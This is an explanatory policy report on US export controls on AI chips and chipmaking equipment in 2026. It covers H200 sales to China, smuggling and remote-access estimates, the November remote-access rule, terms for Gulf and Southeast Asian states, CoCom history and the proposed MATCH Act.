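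The rule limits the total TPP of each chip model sent to China and Macau to half of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there since the model's launch. If American customers had bought a million H200s, for example, Nvidia could export up to 500,000. The limit stops rising once American customers move on to newer chips.

The independent laboratory that tests the chips may check a sample from each shipment instead of every chip. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale.

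The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, and that no such user will have remote access to them. It must describe the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures to BIS, and list planned remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users not named in the licence unless BIS agrees. BIS says it will check these statements, but it needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect buyers in China.

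The 25 per cent payment comes from a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, which Trump signed the day before the BIS rule took effect. The 25 per cent does not appear in the rule itself. The proclamation uses section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, to put a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups and most other domestic uses.

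Baker McKenzie (2026) explains how the two documents work together. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States before going to China, and Nvidia pays the duty when they enter. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules this out. The duty therefore works much like an export tax, although it is formally a tax on imports.

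At the reported H200 price of $27,000, the duty would be up to $6,750 per chip. Nvidia says it has not been able to pass any of this on to customers, so the duty has reduced Nvidia's income rather than raised the price for Chinese buyers.

### From customs ban to Hong Kong stockpile

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. But TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026) reports that Chinese customs told agents the chips could not enter the country in the same week that BIS published its rule. Officials also told technology companies to buy the chips only when necessary. Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) notes that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200.

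Two weeks later the Chinese government conditionally allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200 chips between them. The United States began granting licences in February, and by May it had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had arrived. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the companies had pulled back after guidance from their government. Chinese officials reportedly feared that someone could tamper with the chips while they were in the United States for testing. After meeting Xi Jinping that month, Trump said China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

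In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, reportedly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference (running trained models). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each. The Chinese government wanted these chips kept outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, and let companies send them to Hong Kong, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Engineers on the mainland can use chips in Hong Kong remotely.

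Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, in the three months to July. They rose to $2.4 billion in the three months to October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200.

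Reuters' sources estimated in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because the sales from those two quarters would cover only about 120,000 chips at $27,000 each. Intermediaries may have bought most of the stockpile in sales that Nvidia did not count as Chinese, or the estimate may be too high.

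On 17 November, Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier, leaving Kress as interim chief executive. Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) calls him the most influential corporate voice in the dispute. His successor may lack his close relationship with Trump. The company has since formed a board committee on national security and export controls, and its new chair said the next chief executive would have to handle these issues "very carefully", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

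Huang's departure weakens the campaign in Washington for managed sale, but it did not cause the collapse in sales. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). BIS's January policy remains in force, so Nvidia could resume shipments if both governments allowed it.

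### Why refuse a good chip?

A country that expects to lose access to foreign chips later may be better off without them now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American chips would save China $10 billion this year compared with using worse domestic ones. But buying them would leave Chinese chipmakers with less money and experience, so a cutoff next year would cost China an extra $25 billion. Buying makes sense only if the chance of a cutoff is below 40 per cent (10 divided by 25).

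A lower price does not necessarily change the answer. Buyers save more this year, but domestic suppliers lose more customers, so a later cutoff does more damage.

Chinese officials have good reason to think a cutoff is likely. The US government ended or suspended legal sales of the A800, H800 and H20 within about a year of each chip's launch. The January rule offers little reassurance, because BIS can refuse any application. BIS can also disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", which suspends case-by-case review for exporters using that laboratory until they find another. Lutnick's remark about addiction can only have worried Chinese officials more, because he told the buyer that dependence was the purpose of the sale.

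Chinese companies have different incentives from their government. ByteDance, for example, gets the full benefit of a better chip but bears only a small part of the harm to China from a weaker Huawei, which explains why Chinese companies ordered two million H200s while their government held back the orders. In December 2025 officials considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Limiting the H200 to training is a similar compromise, since Chinese chips are the poorest substitutes for it there.

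### Would sales take customers from Huawei?

Managed sale can deprive Huawei of sales only if Huawei has trouble finding customers. In 2026, Huawei could not make enough accelerators to meet demand. The unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000). With chips that scarce, Chinese customers would mostly have bought imported H200s in addition to Huawei's chips, not instead of them.

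Imports would matter more to Huawei if SMIC and CXMT solved their production problems. Huawei would then need buyers for a much larger output, and customers that had settled on Nvidia might not switch to Huawei. The case for managed sale therefore gets stronger as Chinese production grows. The Chinese government restricted imports even during a shortage, which suggests that it takes the risk of losing customers to Nvidia seriously, although it was also worried about security and future cutoffs.

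Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from about 95 per cent before the controls to 50 per cent in early 2025 and, by Huang's account, almost nothing afterwards. Advocates of selling often cite this fall, but it is poor evidence that Chinese chips can win customers in open competition, because American rules and Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia's best products out.

### How dependent are Chinese developers on Nvidia's software?

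CUDA is Nvidia's set of programming tools and ready-made code for its chips. Programmers have built on it for almost twenty years, and most AI software runs on it with little effort. Programmers who switch to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, have to replace or rewrite the parts of their software tuned for Nvidia chips, then track down new errors and slowdowns. Switching is harder for training, where thousands of chips must work together for weeks, than for inference.

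Four years of export controls have not ended Chinese companies' dependence on Nvidia. Most large Chinese companies still rely heavily on CUDA for training, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips and gone back to Nvidia's. In October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards on order, mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. These cards are weaker than the H200 but comply with the export rules. Nvidia warned that it might supply only 5 to 10 per cent of what they ordered.

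If programmers are slow to leave CUDA, the United States has no urgent need to sell China the H200 to keep them. But they will eventually leave if they cannot get Nvidia chips, and each company that switches improves Huawei's tools for the next. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. If that succeeds, it will be the best evidence so far that China's leading developers can do without CUDA.

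### How much would an H200 add?

The table compares Nvidia's published specifications with those that Huawei announced for the Ascend 950PR.

| | H20 | H200 | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 | about 1,000 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | about 8,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | about 1,600 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing power but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Allowing H200 sales to China was therefore a large concession for training, which depends heavily on processing power, and a much smaller one for generating long answers, where memory bandwidth is often the limit.

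If the reported Hong Kong stockpile is real, it holds about 1.6 times the processing power of all 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that Huawei aimed to make in 2026. Chinese companies' net gain would be smaller if they stopped renting chips abroad once they had their own. Still, approving these imports would probably add more to China's computing supply in the short run than Huawei could in a year.

Selling the same chips to China would take little supply from the United States. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s are worth about $16 billion, which Nvidia's data-centre business earned in less than three weeks in mid-2026. The claim that each sale deprives an American company of a chip is therefore a minor part of the case for denial, which depends mainly on how much the chips would add to China's computing capacity. The 2026 evidence on that question favours denial.

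## Smuggling, rented computing and conditional access in third countries

Withholding accelerators from China works only if Chinese companies cannot get the same computing power another way. Smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and data centres in Southeast Asia rent chips to Chinese companies over the internet. In November 2026 the United States issued its first rule aimed at these rentals. The rule also changed the terms for countries that buy accelerators but control no chokepoint in the supply chain.

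### Why control weakens after a sale

ASML can keep track of its machines because its engineers keep visiting them. Accelerators can run for years without Nvidia's help, so Nvidia cannot track them this way. A server with eight of them fits on a pallet and works in any data centre with enough power and cooling.

BIS has the most control before a chip is exported, when the exporter must check the buyer and may need a licence. American rules still forbid the buyer from passing the chip on to a Chinese company, but BIS has few ways to find out if it does. A resale between two foreign companies may never pass through an American port, and American officials need the host government's cooperation to inspect a foreign data centre. Selling the smuggled chips is legal inside China.

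### How many chips smugglers have moved

Researchers usually count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's computing power at the time.

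Epoch combined two estimates. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch reduces that total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected cases. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch puts at about 25 per cent but possibly as low as 10 or as high as 80. For example, if 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.5 million at 10 per cent and about 190,000 at 80 per cent.

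For the other estimate, Epoch multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

Other researchers have reached similar figures, but the estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers. Epoch's two methods also rely on some of the same press reports.

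Customs records provide a more independent check on the scale of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the gap may not reflect smuggling, since customs agencies often record where goods were made rather than where they last shipped from. If the whole gap were smuggled chips, it would amount to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone, at the prices in the largest American chip-smuggling prosecution.

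### The main cases

In that prosecution, the US Justice Department charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and suggest that much of the rest did too. A plea deal involving Hao Global, a Texas company, covers 1,776 H100s. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that police in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

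The most politically damaging allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. Journalists found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. They suggested that some of the other 50,000 had gone to China. Megaspeed has said that it complies with American export controls, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the chips reached China. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation.

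Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that President Trump later pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating him.

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged cases. If the allegations about either company were wrong, the estimate based on those cases would fall considerably.

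### Training on chips that never enter China

Renting chips abroad makes smuggling unnecessary for many purposes. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, buys Nvidia chips legally and rents them to a Chinese AI company. The company's engineers upload their code and training data, run the job from China and download the finished model. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia on chips that the United States would not let them import.

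Most of the known computing power at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk finds that three sites there hold about 94 per cent of the computing power that Epoch tracks at such sites.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh. In the underlying figures, reported by the Russian technology site ServerNews, remote access would provide 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027. These are shares of 22 and 32 per cent, so "a quarter" somewhat overstates the 2026 share.

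ChinaTalk puts rented chips' share of China's computing power at about a fifth in November 2026. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the share at more than a third in April. The newsletter has changed its model since then, and the gap between the two estimates suggests how rough they are. Rented chips matter more for the most advanced training because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power China can use for such training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

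American officials knew about the rentals for years. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting, because it shipped the user no goods, software or technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States may have left rentals alone deliberately, because they let it watch what Chinese companies were doing, kept those companies as customers and preserved leverage for later. It is easier to end a lease than to reverse a sale. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

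BIS was stricter about data centres that Chinese companies own. These data centres already needed licences for advanced chips, whatever country they were in. Even so, BIS told legitimate operators in May 2026 that they could keep using the chips they had. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without a decision.

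### The rule of November 2026

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is

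12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

With Nvidia's newer B200, it takes only 334 chips. The H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 model came to about 2.7 times the threshold.

An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster across buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them work as a single pool, even if they are far apart.

Chip sellers must also find out about their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a seller must obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including checks on who owns or controls each customer. If the operator refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knows a licence is necessary. The rule also covers indirect arrangements, so a data centre may need a licence to serve a non-Chinese company that is training a model for a Chinese one (Holland & Knight).

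If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that, those without one face restrictions on future purchases.

BIS exempts computing power that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest things like videos and products. The operator must file a report to use this exemption.

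The rule also requires licences for shipments to particular countries, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers.

| Destination | Who is exempt | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, if the exporter files monthly reports | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Shipments where the recipient and all end users are on an approved list | Presumption of approval |

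The data-centre rule still applies despite these exemptions. An American company in Johor can receive chips without a country licence, but its supplier needs a licence if the company will rent more than the threshold amount of computing to ByteDance for training.

### Where the rule could fail

The clearest gap is in the United States itself. A chip in a Virginia data centre has not been exported, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that BIS has few tools for restricting access to data centres on American soil.

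The recommender exemption could be a larger gap, because ByteDance runs one of the world's biggest recommender systems and the same chips can train a language model. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one unnamed short-video company, probably ByteDance. The exemption covers only computing power used exclusively for recommendations, but an inspector would need detailed records of the jobs run on each cluster to confirm that.

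Intermediaries may also hide the real customer, as smugglers already do. Small data centres are less of a concern for advanced training. Replacing 1.2 million H100-equivalents while staying under the threshold would take about 1,600 sites, and linking them to train one large model would make them subject to the rule. The small sites could still answer users' requests, which needs much less coordination between sites.

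BIS could undermine the rule by granting licences. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said what factors it will consider for data centres. BIS's commitment to the rule is also uncertain, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it.

Its legal basis is open to challenge too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it has not become law. BIS now also argues that a 2023 rule already covered chips in data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. On this reading, operators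 broke the law by signing leases that BIS's advice had seemed to allow. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about these past arrangements contestable.

In ChinaTalk's model, China's supply for advanced training falls a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of its rented computing power that BIS stops by enforcing the rule. To set China back the six months in the article's title, BIS would have to stop roughly half of the rentals.

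### Tracking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that their AI chips stay in authorised places, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists it among several pending bills on Chinese access to computing power.

One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

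distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Southern China is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there. Slow networks can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but it can appear closer only if someone extracts its key or the signing hardware and has another device answer for it.

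Tracking would have been useful in the Megaspeed case, in which nobody outside the company seems to know where 50,000 chips are. But it would do nothing about rentals, because a rented chip in Johor is in the place it is supposed to be. Tracking also makes buyers suspicious, as Nvidia found with the H20 in China.

### From three tiers to separate terms

Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates all want accelerators, and none of them could stop American chip production by retaliating. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set terms for all such countries with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

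| Tier | Terms under the Diffusion Rule | Terms since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 close allies | Almost no limits on chips | No country licence |
| Most other countries | A cap of about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with more for approved operators | No caps; some need licences and others, such as Poland and Switzerland, do not |
| China, Russia and other embargoed countries | Presumption of denial | Licences still required, with case-by-case review of some chips for China |

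Small orders in the middle tier did not count towards the cap. A customer there could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that cloud companies wanting to exceed the caps would have had to limit Chinese equipment in their data centres and report regularly on where their advanced chips were. By restricting the whole world first and then offering exemptions, BIS would have gained leverage over operators everywhere. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a sweeping, interventionist framework that covered where importers could use chips and how they had to protect them.

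The Diffusion Rule's replacement is lighter for most countries but less predictable. Exports to about 45 countries now need a licence, whoever the buyer is, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also threatens import restrictions or a lower export control status for countries whose governments tolerate evasion. A country like Malaysia now has access that depends on how American officials judge its behaviour, instead of the known quota it would have had under the Diffusion Rule.

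### What Gulf and Southeast Asian states gave in return

The United Arab Emirates got the best terms in either region. In July 2026 the United States let the UAE government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. The United States also eased controls on technology for oil and gas production (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*).

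The Commerce Department justified this by citing the country's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February, and its investments in the United States, which the department valued at more than $1 trillion. G42 had also sold its holdings in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Chinese equipment. In 2025 the Emirati government promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

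Saudi Arabia made similar investment promises but still needs licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

Malaysia has mostly offered to police the trade. Since July 2025 it has required permits for exports of American AI chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Within days, BIS still added Malaysia to the list of countries that need licences.

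Cooperation may still help with individual applications. National Law Review (2026) explains that BIS will consider how effective each of the five countries' export controls are and how well its government works with American enforcement officials. But the exemption for American companies puts local companies at a disadvantage. Microsoft can bring chips into Johor without a country licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. Malaysia's data-centre boom may therefore continue, but with the country having less control over who owns the chips.

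### Dependence on American models

A country with no accelerators of its own can still use AI by paying an American company for access to its models. Such a country is easier to cut off than one that owns chips. If the United States stops selling chips, those already delivered keep working, but an American company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Access resumed on 1 July.

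The order followed concerns about the models' hacking ability, which also makes them useful for finding and fixing flaws in a country's own networks. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, conclude that access to such models is becoming part of national defence, although they note that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

They do not think most states can solve the problem by training their own leading models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. The cost of training at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, which would make it 8 to 43 times as high after three years.

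They recommend several cheaper measures:

- negotiating guarantees of access with the United States
- running models on computers at home
- keeping open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a fallback
- sharing capacity with neighbouring countries
- training specialists and improving basic computer security

Guarantees are probably the weakest of these options for a state that cannot threaten to retaliate. American allies already had contracts in June, which did not help them. Running models at home protects a state better, but it requires accelerators, which the state has to buy while American licensing terms allow it.

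Open-weight models are the only fallback that no government can withdraw once a country has downloaded them, but they are less capable than the best closed models. In a July 2026 test of 41 software flaws, Moonshot's Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models averaged about 20 successes. Using open-weight models also creates some dependence on China, whose companies make the best ones, and American lawmakers have discussed restricting their use.

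The November rule is meant to slow Chinese developers, but it may also weaken this fallback by leaving other countries with older models. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

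## Allies that hold chokepoints

The Netherlands and Japan make machines that every advanced chip factory needs, so the United States cannot set terms for them as easily as it can for Malaysia, which controls no chokepoint. American controls on chipmaking equipment have limited effect while Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling to China. Congress is close to passing the MATCH Act, which would give both governments a few months to adopt matching controls before the United States applied its own to their companies.

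### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

Withholding a product works only if everyone who sells a good substitute withholds theirs too. Each supplier loses sales by withholding, and if the others withhold, it can gain by selling to their customers.

The table shows this for two supplier countries, A and B, with invented payoffs. Each earns 4 if both sell to a rival power and 7 if it sells alone. If both withhold, neither earns anything, but each gains security it values at 5.

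| Illustrative payoffs (A, B) | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A sells | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both countries do better if both withhold than if both sell. But A gets more by selling, whether B withholds (7 instead of 5) or sells (4 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Without an enforceable agreement, both will sell.

Suppliers also differ in how much they fear the buyer. If B values the added security at only 3, it would prefer that both suppliers sell, and even a perfectly enforced agreement to withhold would leave it worse off. A then has to pay B or threaten it. With these numbers, B will withhold only if the penalty for selling is more than 4.

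The top right corner of the table resembles what happened after 2022, when American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies fell while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's rose. Tokyo Electron makes direct substitutes for some American machines, but no American company makes immersion DUV lithography machines. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon do. The United States most wants a ban on selling these machines to China, but the ban costs the Netherlands and Japan far more than it costs the United States.

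### CoCom

The United States had the same problem with the Soviet Union. In 1949 it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which eventually had 17 members, including most of NATO and Japan. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that no member would sell to the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell a listed item needed an exception, which any other member could veto. CoCom was never based on a treaty because some governments did not want to draw attention to it.

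*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how the Soviet Union obtained restricted technology despite CoCom, the Cold War export control system run by the United States and its allies. Members requested thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. The United States also used exceptions, including one for a sale of precision grinding machines that probably made Soviet missiles more accurate. Soviet agents also stole technology on a large scale. The US Defense Department calculated that the thefts cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade.

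The best-known violation fits the payoff table. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar machines.

American attempts to force the allies to comply went badly. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline and extended them to European companies. European governments told their companies to fulfil their contracts despite the sanctions, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

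CoCom's effect is hard to judge. A former head of the Pentagon's export control programme estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to make good use of foreign technology mattered more.

Coordinating export controls against China is expected to be harder than it was against the Soviet bloc under CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export control committee. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands faces no direct Chinese military threat. CoCom's decisions also applied to all members at once, while the United States now negotiates with one government at a time. Chinese companies stockpiled machines in the months between the introduction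 of the American rules and the allied ones.

Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless advise against creating a new CoCom, because it would force allies to choose publicly between the United States and China. They recommend keeping controls narrow and not imposing them on allies' companies. The record since 2019 partly supports this. No one has shown that China has got around the ban on EUV machines, the narrowest allied control, but it has got around broader controls on DUV machines and accelerators. Their advice does not solve the problem of delays, however, because China can keep buying from the slowest ally if allies do not adopt rules together.

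### What the MATCH Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced in April, is meant to end those delays with a deadline. It would have two main sets of controls.

Rep. Baumgartner's bill would ban sales of certain "chokepoint" equipment to any buyer in China. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from his office, says the ban would cover at least immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers. An amendment then removed the etching tools, leaving only lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Lam Research, an American company, is a leading maker of cryogenic etching tools, so the amendment spared it and left the ban to fall almost entirely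 on companies in allied countries.

The other set applies to every plant run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, including their subsidiaries. Suppliers would need licences to sell these plants almost anything or to service their machines, and officials would refuse them. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that the sponsors want to restrict whole companies to stop them from moving machines from older plants to advanced ones.

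The House bill as introduced sets out the following timetable:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What US officials must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin talks with allied supplier countries |
| 60 days | List the equipment and plants covered |
| 150 days | Certify that every allied supplier has equivalent controls, or name those that do not |
| Up to 240 days | Same decision, if officials grant a single extension because an ally is taking verifiable steps |
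| 5 years | Nothing, because the law expires |

If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would claim jurisdiction over that ally's machines through the foreign direct product rule and similar powers. It could also restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential American components. The bill would cover foreign-made items with any controlled American content. Officials could lift the controls for an ally that later adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

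The bill therefore provides the kind of penalty that B needs in the payoff table. It also sets one deadline for all suppliers, which reduces each ally's fear that a competitor will keep selling after its own suppliers stop.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that no future president could reverse the controls alone. That would be a large change, since the executive now writes and suspends most export rules, but the five-year expiry makes it less permanent than ChinaTalk suggests. The Senate version also gives the administration more discretion. Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026) explains that Commerce would have to act only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation could decline to make that finding.

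In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill no longer bans toolmakers outright from servicing restricted machines, an important concession, though they would still need American permission. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December and still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

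### The sponsors' case and the allies' objections

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that current rules punish American companies without stopping China. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says the bill would apply controls uniformly to American and allied companies. The difference in current rules is clearest in servicing. ChinaTalk points out that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may.

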